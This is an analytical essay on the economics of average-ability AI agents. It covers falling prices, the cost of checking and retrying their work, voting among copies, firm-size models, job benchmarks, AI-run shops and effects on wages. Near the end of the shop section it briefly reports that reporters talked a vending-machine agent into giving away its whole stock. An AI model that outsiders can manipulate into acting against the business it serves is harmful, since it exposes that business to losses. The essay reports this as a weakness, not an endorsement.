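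The fourfold figure is a cautious estimate of the fall in cost to whoever runs the model, while the 13-fold figure is the fall in what customers pay. Genewein and colleagues attribute the difference to price competition and more efficient ways of serving models. The timing of the price falls supports this explanation. When a model first reaches a given score, the price of that score falls 75-fold a year, but two years later it falls only 4.7-fold a year, which is close to the cost trend. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competitors catch up. A reader of their article adds that AI companies run at a loss, so investors may be paying for part of the fall in price.

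How fast prices fall also depends on the test. They fell 7- to 10-fold a year on the games and 16- to 19-fold on maths. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a 5- to 10-fold fall, and cites earlier estimates for particular tests and scores that range from about threefold to a thousandfold.

Answering a benchmark question is not the same as doing a job, however. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) tracked posted prices for 3,208 models. Adjusted for quality, prices roughly halved each year, but the price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models use many more tokens. The rate of halving is also uncertain. When Zhu left out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models barely changed, but the estimated rate of decline changed by about two-thirds. The most likely interpretation is that AI is getting cheaper very quickly for buyers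 who are content with last year's standard of work, and much more slowly for those who always want the newest reasoning model.

### When does an unreliable agent pay?

Cheap work is a bad bargain if somebody has to redo it. Say that a person does a job for h, an agent costs c, checking its work costs r, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If checking catches every failure and a person then does the failed jobs, the average cost of using the agent is

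c + r + (1 − p) × h

This is less than h when

p × h > c + r

A set of accounts might cost $100 from a person and $2 from Clerk, plus $20 for checking Clerk's work. If Clerk gets half of the sets right and a person redoes the rest, the average cost is $22 + $50 = $72, so delegating to Clerk saves money. If Clerk gets only a fifth right, the average cost is $22 + $80 = $102, so using the person from the start is cheaper. The break-even success rate is 22%.

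Each failure wastes only $22, so at these prices a firm should keep using Clerk, even though it would not keep a human bookkeeper who got three out of four sets of accounts wrong.

The formula also shows why even a 13-fold fall in the price of AI might change very little. If Clerk became free, the break-even rate would drop only from 22% to 20%, because checking accounts for nearly all the cost. If Clerk still cost $2 but a program could do the checking for $1, the break-even rate would drop to 3%. Another reader of Roodman and Bye similarly argued that the price of finished work includes retries and paying the person who signs it off, and that this price probably falls much more slowly than the price of a benchmark score.

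All this assumes perfect checking. Suppose that the check catches nine failures in ten and that each bad set of accounts that slips through costs the firm L. With p = 0.5, the average cost is

22 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × L)

If L is $500, this comes to $92 and Clerk is still worth using, but if L is $1,000, it comes to $117 and Clerk isn't. Clerk is equally reliable in both cases, so a firm can't rely on success rate alone to decide whether to use an agent.

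### Trying again

When Clerk fails, the firm can run it again instead of calling in a person. If attempts are independent, a success takes 1/p attempts and costs (c + r) / p on average. At p = 0.5 that is $44, compared with $72 for calling in a person after the first failure. At p = 0.2 it is $110, so Clerk still isn't worth using. The break-even rate is still 22%, because (c + r) / p < h is the earlier inequality rearranged.

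When a computer can check the work, using many agents makes up for much of what each one lacks in ability. An agent that succeeds one time in five has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89).

Real attempts are not independent. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues had a model try to fix bugs in real software, with automatic tests to check the fixes. It fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system of the time fixed 43%, so a weaker model beat a stronger one by trying more often. But if every attempt had had an independent 15.9% chance of success, ten attempts per bug would have fixed 82% of the bugs and 250 would have fixed practically all of them. Instead, 44% remained unfixed after 250 attempts. Today's agents fix far more bugs on the first attempt, but they too get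 some problems wrong every time.

Repeated attempts also produce more wrong answers that pass the check. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan studied this in *Inference Scaling fLaws* (2024), using programming problems whose tests let some wrong programs through. Suppose 5% of a weak agent's attempts are right and another 5% are wrong but pass the check. Half of the work that passes will be wrong, however many times the firm runs the agent. If 50% of a stronger agent's attempts are right and 5% are wrong but pass, only about 9% of the work that passes will be wrong. A better check could close that gap.

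### Voting and shared mistakes

Much work is hard to check. A firm could instead ask several copies of an agent and take the majority answer. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out in 1785 when this helps. If eleven independent voters are each right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right about 75% of the time. With 101 such voters, it is right about 98% of the time. But if the eleven are each right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time, which is worse than asking any one of them.

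A majority vote among copies does little to improve accuracy because the copies tend to make the same mistakes. If eleven Clerks always give the same answer, the majority is right exactly as often as one Clerk.

Majority voting can make a group of copies less accurate than a single copy. If each copy is right 90% of the time on the easy half of the questions and 30% on the tricky half, its average accuracy is 60%. Even if the copies err independently on each question, a majority vote of eleven copies gets nearly all the easy questions right but only 8% of the tricky ones, or 54% overall. So we can't predict whether voting will help from the voters' average accuracy alone.

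Using models from several companies helps less than you might hope, because models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among three wrong answers, they would have matched 33% of the time. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. This makes both voting and checking less effective, since a second model that makes the same mistakes as Clerk won't catch them.

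The best-known argument for mixing different problem solvers comes from the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page. In their 2004 simulation, solvers look for the highest number on a ring of 2,000 random numbers. Each solver has three step lengths, such as 2, 5 and 11. It checks the numbers that many places ahead and moves whenever it finds a higher one. When it gets stuck, the next solver takes over from the same place. Ten solvers picked at random did slightly better on average than the ten that had done best alone, because the best ten had similar step lengths and got stuck in the same places.

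Hong and Page also proved a theorem to the same effect, and in 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized both the theorem and the simulation. She called the theorem trivial because its assumptions guarantee that a large enough random team finds the best answer, while the team of top performers consists of copies of a single solver that sometimes fails to find it. She also argued that the simulation shows the value of randomness, not diversity. Patrick Grim and colleagues later found that teams of the best performers can outperform random ones when the problem is less random, so that skill on one part carries over to another.

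Office work is presumably more like Grim's problems than like a ring of random numbers, so a firm shouldn't expect a random mix of models to beat the best one. But an AI company that starts a thousand instances of one model is running the kind of team that looks artificial in the theorem, one made up of copies of a single solver. Adding a somewhat weaker model that fails on different questions can help such a team more than adding another copy.

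Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that many agents working in parallel will make AI dramatically more capable. One reason to agree with him is that agents often make the same mistakes, so adding more of them helps little when answers are hard to check. This reason is much weaker in maths and programming, where answers can often be checked and only one of a million attempts needs to succeed. Agents that divide up a job also face the separate problem of coordinating their work.

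### Long chains

If a job has ten steps and fails when any one of them fails, a 90% chance of success at each step gives the whole job only about a 35% chance. Raising the chance at each step to 99% raises the job's chance to about 90%.

The economist Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his model, a product's value depends on the quality of the work on every task, multiplied together, and a firm can't replace one good worker with two mediocre ones. Good workers are therefore worth most to firms whose other workers are also good.

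Suppose a product is worth $1 million if all ten of its tasks succeed and nothing otherwise. If nine of the workers are 99% reliable, using a 90% reliable Clerk for the tenth task instead of another 99% reliable worker costs the firm $82,000 on average. If the other nine are only 90% reliable, the same choice costs $35,000. So the firms with the most reliable workers lose the most by using an average agent, and they would be wise to keep it away from any task whose failure would make the product worthless.

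A chain of steps is much less likely to fail when someone can check each one. Suppose a perfect check follows every step and a failed step gets one independent retry. Each step then succeeds 99% of the time and the whole job 90% of the time. The retries add at most about a tenth to the agents' work, not counting the checks. Retries replace quality with quantity, which Kremer's model rules out. His argument is strongest for jobs where errors stay hidden until much later, as when engineers discover a mistake in a bridge's foundations after building the deck.

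### Why copy the average worker at all?

If an employer can copy any worker, it seems to make little sense to copy an average one. Sherwin Rosen's *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) explains why small differences in talent can lead to enormous differences in income. Several mediocre concerts don't substitute for a great one, and recordings let one singer serve the whole market. Copying lets one bookkeeper do the same.

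Robin Hanson extends this argument in *The Age of Em* (2016). He imagines that engineers learn to scan human brains and run them on computers as emulations, or "ems". Employers can copy whichever ems they like, and competition leads to most ems being descended from perhaps a thousand or fewer extraordinarily productive people, rather than from people of average ability.

Hanson's conclusion depends on human brains all being about the same size, which means an emulation of the best accountant alive should cost about as much to run as an emulation of a bad one. But better AI models usually cost more to run. On Li and Bye's figures, hardware that runs one agent on a top model could run between 11 and 57 agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

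Ems are also copies of people who already exist, whereas developers have to build a good model before anyone can copy it. If the best planner anyone has built is about as good as the median manager, copying it only produces average planners. This will be common because AI abilities are so uneven that the same model may be brilliant at maths and ordinary at running a project.

Where a better model does exist, the choice depends largely on checking. Suppose a strong model costs $20 an attempt and succeeds 90% of the time, while a weak one costs $1 and succeeds 50% of the time. With independent attempts and perfect checks, (c + r) / p gives the cost of each finished job:

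| Cost of each check | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $22.78 | $3.00 |
| $20 | $44.44 | $42.00 |
| $50 | $77.78 | $102.00 |

The weak model is far cheaper when a program does the checking. The strong model becomes cheaper once a check costs more than about $23, because the weak model wastes so much of the checker's time.

If both models became ten times cheaper, the strong one would be the better choice whenever a check cost more than about $2.30. Using the weak model would then save $1.90 per attempt instead of $19. A saving of $19 may justify some extra checking, but one of $1.90 hardly ever will, so Hanson's argument looks better as compute gets cheaper, at least for work that people have to check.

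Scarce compute has the opposite effect. Epoch AI expects that if demand keeps exceeding supply, the best models will become more expensive and everyday users will move to smaller, cheaper ones. Those users may not lose much capability, because small models soon match what the best models could do shortly before. The price of a new level of performance also falls fastest at first, so the early part of the wait saves users the most money.

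Choosing a cheaper, less capable agent can be a mistake when there is an opponent, though. Genewein and colleagues make an exception for adversarial work such as cyber-defence, where the attackers also have good models. Similarly, a legal agent at a fiftieth of the price is not worth buying if the other side's better agent wins the case. A company matching invoices to payments has no opponent and can check the totals with a spreadsheet.

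## What happens when average agents are organised into teams and firms?

Copies of an agent can retry a job or vote on an answer without cooperating. But most large jobs need cooperation, because people divide them into parts that have to fit together. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) models this by giving every worker, human or AI, two kinds of ability. Competence is how well a worker does tasks itself, and coordination is how well it works with others as their number grows.

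### Why firms stop growing

Their worked example has two tasks, coding and writing, and a firm needs both. To find a firm's competence, L, they average its workers' coding scores, average their writing scores, and take the harmonic mean of the two:

L = 2 / (1/coding + 1/writing)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower number. Someone who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing gets 1.8, although the ordinary average is 5.

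In a firm of m workers with an average coordination score of k, each worker produces

L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(k−1)

The middle factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. The last factor combines two effects. Workers build on what their colleagues produce, which multiplies output by (1+m)^k, but they also split their attention among those colleagues, which divides output by 1+m. When k is below 1, the loss from split attention is larger than the gain from colleagues' work, and the net loss grows with the firm.

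Output per worker therefore rises to a peak and then falls. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives the best size for a firm:

m = 1.75/(1−k) − 1

The best firm size is 6 workers when k is 0.75 and 174 when k is 0.99. The formula doesn't include competence, so a firm whose workers get better at their tasks produces more but has no reason to hire more people. If k is above 1, there is no best size, because every extra worker makes all the others more productive.

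### Fourteen people

The example has six coders, who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and six writers, who score the reverse. All twelve score 0.75 at coordination. There are also two coordinators, who score 1 at both tasks and 0.97 at coordination. Output sells for 0.30 a unit, and anyone can earn 0.25 by leaving the industry. The unit of money is the cost of running one copy of an AI, introduced later.

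A firm of six coders has a competence of 1.8, and each coder produces 5.0 units and earns 1.49. A firm of three coders and three writers averages 5 at both tasks, so its competence is 5. Each person in it produces 13.8 units and earns 4.13, though no one's individual skills have improved. Imas and colleagues call this gain "mosaic intelligence".

A coordinator working alone would earn 0.70, less than anybody else, so a benchmark that tested people one at a time would rank coordinators last. But adding a coordinator to a balanced team of six raises the team's total output from 82.7 units to 91.0, even though it lowers the average task scores. With two such teams of seven, coordinators earn 2.41 and specialists earn 4.15.

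### Adding an average AI

The first AI in the example matches the average person. It scores 1.69 at both tasks, the average of the fourteen people's individual competence scores, and 0.78 at coordination, which is also the human average. Imas and colleagues count it as "minimal AGI", a category that also includes better systems, as long as they don't beat the best human at every task and their coordination stays below 1.

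This is a low bar. Eight of the fourteen people score only 1 at coding, so the AI codes better than the median person, but every coder scores 9. The AI would pass a test against the median of everyone, which is how Genewein and colleagues define AGI, but fail badly against the median of people who have the skill, which is the standard for Competent AGI.

Firms of about seven copies produce 4.95 units per copy, so a unit costs them 0.20. Anyone can start such a firm, and competition brings the price down from 0.30 to 0.20. A balanced human team still produces nearly three times as much per head. Copies of one model all have the same strengths and weaknesses, so combining them adds nothing to their competence.

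All fourteen people keep their jobs, but specialists' pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90 and coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30. Coordinators lose a larger share of their pay, 46% against 30%, because they have a worse alternative. An AI firm would pay 2.90 for a specialist, who can replace 2.9 copies, but only about 0.99 for a coordinator, by the same formula. Human teams have to match the AI firm's offer to keep their specialists, which leaves less for the coordinator.

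These wages are in units of computing cost, and the product's price has fallen by a third. A specialist's pay would buy 13.8 units of the product before the AI arrived and 14.4 afterwards, while a coordinator's would buy 8.0 before and 6.4 afterwards. If other prices stay the same, specialists are worse off unless they spend more than about 90% of their pay on this product.

### Better at tasks or better at working together

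The example has a deep market, where buyers will take almost any amount, and a niche market, where demand runs out at 200 units. Imas and colleagues then improve the AI's competence alone, its coordination alone, and both together.

| AI | Task scores | Coordination | Specialist pay | Coordinator pay | Out of work | AI firms in the deep market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 4.15 | 2.41 | Nobody | None |
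| Average | 1.69 | 0.78 | 2.90 | 1.30 | Nobody | About 7 copies each |
| Better at tasks | 12 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.48 | Nobody | About 7 copies each |
| Better at coordination | 1.69 | 1.60 | 0.41 | 0.25 | About half the coordinators | One giant firm |
| Better at both | 12 | 1.05 | 0.27 | 0.25 | Both coordinators | One giant firm |

An AI that beats every human at both tasks makes output so cheap that specialists' pay falls by 90%. They still produce 13.8 units each, but a unit now sells for less than 0.03. Coordinators now earn more than specialists, because a coordinator in an AI firm raises the output of very productive copies. The AI firms still have about seven copies each.

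Coordination has a different effect. The next table shows the output per copy of an AI that stays at 1.69 on both tasks, calculated with the output formula. For comparison, a person in a balanced human team produces 13.8.

| Coordination | 7 copies | 1,000 copies | 1 million copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 4.9 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.90 | 6.3 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| 1.10 | 9.6 | 19.3 | 38.6 |

At 0.78, a firm of a million copies would be hopeless. At 1.10, each copy produces nearly three times as much as a person in a good team, although it is less than a fifth as good at coding as a coder. The largest firm always has the lowest costs, so a single AI firm takes over the deep market. In the niche market it would run out of customers, so human firms survive there.

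With both improvements, the specialists keep their jobs in the niche market because they are cheap compared with compute. They earn 0.27, barely more than the 0.25 they could get elsewhere. Imas and colleagues don't consider what happens if the AI improves further.

Much of this employment depends on the low outside wage. If people could earn 1 elsewhere, as much as a copy costs to run, the average AI would still leave everybody in work, but nobody would accept a wage of 0.39 or 0.48. Imas and colleagues try this higher outside wage with an AI that scores 4 at both tasks. When its coordination rises past 0.85, firms of about eleven copies become cheaper than human teams, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once. At that point the AI is still less than half as good as a specialist at the specialist's own task, and its coordination is well below 1.

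### How far to trust the model

Imas and colleagues stress that these scenarios follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. They admit the output formula is a little "ad hoc". They also assume that competition keeps every firm at zero profit, that people's skills never change, and that anyone can rent any number of copies at a fixed price. In practice, they expect regulation, limited capacity and competition among AI providers to prevent a single firm from taking over.

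The assumption I'd worry about most if I were a specialist is that only one AI model exists. -

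## What paid work have AI agents been able to do?

In Imas and colleagues' model, everyone's pay depends on how good the AI is at its tasks. Several groups have tried to measure how good real agents are by giving them work that people had been paid to do. The two best-known attempts came out within weeks of each other in autumn 2025. The best model did nearly as well as experienced professionals in one, but the best agent in the other failed on 97.5% of projects.

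### Nearly half, or one in forty

OpenAI reported encouraging results in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which covered 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work. The tasks, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan, took an expert about seven hours on average. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared the model's version with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, won or tied 48% of the comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting 71% for GPT-5.2.

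Someone as good as the human experts would win or tie at least half the time, so 48% is close to parity. OpenAI chose its professionals for their strong careers, so they were presumably better than the median worker.

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as animation, architecture and game design. Half the projects had taken the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the average was 29 hours. Each agent received the client's brief and files, and evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Agents often delivered poor or unfinished work, and some of their files wouldn't open.

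Part of the difference is due to the length of the jobs. If an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of work without a fatal mistake, it finishes a seven-hour job 48% of the time and a 29-hour job only 5% of the time. Those figures closely match the two results, but length can't be the whole explanation. Half the freelance projects took 11.5 hours or less, and the same agent should finish at least 30% of those, or at least 15% of all the projects.

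How well agents perform also depends on the kind of work. Most GDPval tasks end in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, which language models are well suited to producing. An agent that edits a video has to watch the result, and the agents of 2025 were bad at that.

The standards also differ. In GDPval, a flawed document can still win if the human's is worse. The freelancers had already sold their work, so an agent had to match work good enough to sell. The standards differ in programming too. SWE-bench uses automatic tests to check fixes for real software bugs. Human maintainers rejected half of the AI fixes that had passed because the code was poor or ignored the project's conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026).

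Both 2025 results are several generations of models old, and the 2.5% in particular shouldn't be taken as a figure for today's agents.

### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

GDPval gives the model everything it needs at the start. Employees usually have to find out what their boss wants, where the files are and what the team tried last year. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better when they got more context, so models should do worse in ordinary jobs when context is missing.

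Epoch AI has tested whether AI can do its staff's work. In February 2026 one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to hand over his tasks to AI, which failed all of them. He expected that to change by the end of the decade. In October Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch AI marked their work by the standards it applies to its staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summed up the verdict as "not yet". Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the marks.

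*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of overall capability, and none met the employee standard.

A mark of 65% doesn't mean that a model can do 65% of the job, because someone still has to find and fix what it got wrong. If an article needs ten things and the draft has six or seven of them, the draft is useful only if an editor can find the missing ones in less time than it takes to write the article. Eleven tasks at one unusual employer are also a small sample, and a research group's work is probably harder than the median office job.

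In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis describe 206 tasks from fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable, such as chip design, finance, law and biology. They think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of the economy, as GDPval does, because AI's effects are so uneven. GPT-6.2 Astra came top, despite doing badly at software engineering. Their choice of fields makes sense for comparing the best models, but it leaves out a lot of the ordinary work that an average-ability agent would do. They also remark that many tasks already don't justify the price of Fable 5.2, so those tasks should be used to test a cheaper model.

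### Half the time or four times in five?

METR measures agents by the length of the tasks they can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the "50% time horizon", which is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. To find it, METR times people on software tasks, runs each model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the model's success rate from the human time. The 80% horizon is the human time at which the same curve predicts 80% success.

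The 50% horizons have grown very quickly. GPT-5's was about 2 hours 17 minutes in 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours early in 2026, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In January she had expected the record to be about 24 hours by the end of the year. METR added longer tasks in November, as described in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

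Few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time, and the horizon shrinks dramatically when the required success rate goes up. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) gives 12 hours at 50% and only 70 minutes at 80%. It attributes both figures to GPT-6 Astra, but the 12 hours matches METR's estimate for Opus 4.6. A curve of the kind METR fits, drawn through those two points, would give these horizons:

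| Success rate | Length of task for a human expert |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 70 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes |
| 95% | 5 minutes |

The bottom two rows are extrapolations. METR doesn't publish horizons at very high success rates because it would need many more short tasks to measure them. But these estimates show why a model can finish a day and a half of work and still be a poor choice for running a payroll unsupervised.

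Failures are concentrated in certain tasks, though. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This is much better for an employer than a 50% chance of success on every task, because a firm that learns which tasks the agent always gets right can give it only those.

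The time horizon estimates are rough. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time hardly changes under different assumptions, but that a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. A measured horizon of 40 hours, or one working week, might then really be 17 hours or 92. Cotra reported a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. An extra hour of human time also doesn't always add the same difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and found that for AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than those that take two minutes, while the increase in difficulty from 30 minutes to five hours is much larger.

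METR's timings come from skilled professionals who have about five years' experience but no prior context for each task. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and somebody who knows the project would be faster. The tasks also have clear instructions, and a computer can mark them.

AI agents do worse on messier work. For the November update, METR asked models to design AI evaluations that its staff could use. Faisal reports that the staff wouldn't have used any of the evaluations, although Claude Opus 5.5 came close, with a rating of "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model had been "clearly below the bar".

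OpenAI and Google have published data on how well AI does the work their employees give it. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares this data with the horizons predicted from benchmark scores. For the best models of 1 September, he gets a predicted 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the real figure at OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the real figure at Google (about 9 minutes). When he compares the companies' models with predictions for those same models, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

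Some of that gap may come from requests that no one could complete. If these made up more than a fifth of the requests at every length, no model could reach 80% at any length, an objection Naam discusses. The predictions also rely on converting scores from one index into METR's hours. But OpenAI said in November that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones, so the gap seems real, though its size is uncertain.

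### Can an agent run a shop?

Andon Labs, an AI safety start-up, has put agents in charge of real businesses. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market in San Francisco under an agent called Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models. According to *World's first AI store manager*, Luna had $100,000 to spend, and it signed a lease, haggled with suppliers and hired people.

Huxiu reports that the shop lost $62,000 in its first four months, and that Luna fell behind with the rent and granted leave too freely. An SFGate reporter who visited in September found no customers, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). But Schäfer reports in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that the staff seem happy with their boss.

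In August Luna decided to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. A human manager might well have done so sooner, but Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). Andon Labs says that Luna gave repeated warnings before recommending the dismissal, and that people reviewed the decision and carried it out. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) adds that agents have trouble acting unless something prompts them. This is a serious weakness in a manager, who has to notice problems that nobody reports, such as a lack of customers.

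Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm managed by an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. After about a month, the café had taken in $5,700 and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, according to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. Mona set up the electricity and internet, advertised for staff, got a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a few employees, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

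Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blames Mona's limited memory. Once an old order drops out of the text the model can process at once, the agent can't recall placing it. Andon Labs also hoped that the early losses were mostly setup costs. That's a fair point about San Francisco too, because most new shops spend heavily before they earn anything. Three days after Landymore wrote that Mona was driving the café out of business, PYMNTS described the café as a success in *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026).

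Neither trial compared the agent with a median shopkeeper given the same budget and street, so the losses can't show whether Luna is better or worse than one. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, also doubts that the shop has any clear purpose beyond marketing Andon Labs. If it doesn't, even an excellent manager might have lost money there. The specific mistakes are better evidence than the totals, since an ordinary café manager would remember last week's gloves.

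An earlier agent that ran a vending machine failed in a different way when reporters from the *Wall Street Journal* talked it into giving away its entire stock. A test with an honest client can't reveal that weakness, but customers will quickly exploit it in a business open to the public.

### Who uses AI, and who profits?

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The share is over 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, but only 16% used it daily. The two figures don't conflict, because the Census Bureau counts each business once, whatever its size, while Gallup counts people.

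Although AI models have improved, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit stayed at 37% in McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*. McKinsey and the Census Bureau survey different sets of companies, so the two percentages can't meaningfully be multiplied together.

One explanation is that firms have to change their software, contracts and habits before they can profit from a new tool, which can take years however good the tool is. This probably explains why many firms don't use AI at all. But it doesn't explain Epoch AI's results or Andon Labs' losses, because both organisations were eager to give agents the work, and the agents still didn't do it well enough.

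Those cases repeatedly suggest that the agents lack memory over weeks, judgement about what is worth doing, and the ability to act without a prompt. Most jobs also involve many tasks besides using a computer, as Mollick (2026) points out in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. If this explanation is right, better scores in maths and coding won't raise profits much, which fits McKinsey's flat figure.

The third possible explanation is the cost of checking the AI's work. Under the earlier delegation formula, if the usable GDPval documents were the 48% that won or tied, a firm would save money only if checking a seven-hour job took less than about 3.4 hours. Small savings on each job are easy to miss in a company's accounts. This explanation predicts that AI will spread fastest where a computer can do the checking, which fits the high share of computing firms that use it. But models are also best at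 software, so the missing-abilities explanation predicts the same pattern.

Work that models do well but only a person can check, such as drafting contracts, could show whether firms' use of AI is limited more by checking or by the models' abilities. If checking is the obstacle, firms should use AI most where a senior person already reads every draft, as in many law firms, and least where nobody does. If abilities are the obstacle, this review shouldn't make much difference. The price of running the models is a less likely obstacle for ordinary work, since the price of a fixed standard of performance has been falling about 13-fold a year while the share of companies seeing an effect on profits hasn't changed.

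The evidence so far suggests that AI agents don't take over whole jobs mainly because they lack some of the abilities needed. They are often good enough to do parts of jobs, and there slow adoption and the need to check their work seem to limit their use more than missing abilities do.

### Where an average agent already pays

An agent doesn't need to outperform the best person to be worth using on a job that takes minutes or a few hours, if the files contain everything it needs and mistakes show up quickly. The clearest example is fixing bugs in well-tested software. Another is drafting a document for an expert who would otherwise have edited a junior colleague's draft. Firms can often use a cheaper model than the best one for this drafting.

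The case for AI agents is much weaker in jobs that last weeks, depend on what happened last month, or involve people who may try to cheat the agent. Running a shop involves all three. Mona might have been good value as an assistant that got the café its permits and electricity, with someone else ordering the bread.

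## What would average-ability agents do to wages and employment?

An agent can affect what a job pays without taking the job from anyone. Suppose a bookkeeper and a copy of Clerk can do the same work, and an employer can rent as many copies as it wants. If a copy costs *r* an hour and produces *a* times as much per hour as the bookkeeper, Clerk can do an hour's worth of her work for *r/a*. No employer who can use Clerk will pay the bookkeeper more than that for an hour.

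With r = $2 and a = 1, the ceiling on her pay is $2 an hour. Clerk doesn't have to be brilliant to set a ceiling this low, since an agent that produces ten times as much as she does and costs $20 an hour sets the same one. Her ceiling rises only in proportion to her advantage over Clerk, so if she does twice as much work as a copy does, a is 0.5 and her ceiling is $4. The exception is work where quantity can't replace quality, so an average agent puts no ceiling on a brilliant lawyer's fee as long as the client needs brilliance.

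The cost of using an agent includes checking and redoing its work. In the earlier example, a correct set of accounts from Clerk cost $44 including checks and retries, so a person could charge up to that much and still compete. Most of the $44 went on checking, so a fall in the cost of checking is probably a bigger threat to bookkeepers than a fall in the price of chips.

We can't predict what people will earn from the ceiling alone. If nobody will work for less than $10 an hour, or the law forbids it, a $2 ceiling leaves no jobs for people in work that Clerk can do. So the same agent could cause low pay in one country and unemployment in another.

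### What raises the ceiling?

When compute is scarce, the price of an agent can be far higher than the cost of its electricity. If every available chip is busy with work worth $50 an hour, an employer who wants a copy of Clerk has to pay $50 an hour, and a human bookkeeper can charge up to that much too. Compute is limited. Even on Li and Bye's highest estimate for the most capable models, agents would supply far fewer hours of work than the world's more than three billion workers do.

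The ceiling also applies only to tasks that agents can do. Say an accountant charges each client $80 and spends one hour on the client's books and one hour meeting the client, so she earns $40 an hour. If Clerk takes over the books for $2 per client, the accountant spends only one hour on each client and earns $78 an hour.

But every other accountant can also serve twice as many clients. If slightly lower fees bring in twice as many clients, she keeps most of the gain. If the number of clients stays the same, half of all accountants' hours are surplus, and they will undercut each other until some of them leave the profession. So workers can lose from automation even when no machine can do their remaining tasks.

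Finally, some **customers prefer people**. If a customer would pay $15 more for an hour with a human tutor than with an equally good agent, the tutor's ceiling is $17 instead of $2. It is hard to say how long this preference would last. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks whether you would insist on a human therapist if you could have an AI system that worked as well as a team of the world's best, knew you perfectly and never got tired. He assumes that enough extra compute can make up for the lack of a human touch. That may be right for medical diagnosis, but it seems doubtful for the work of a priest.

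### Does comparative advantage protect workers?

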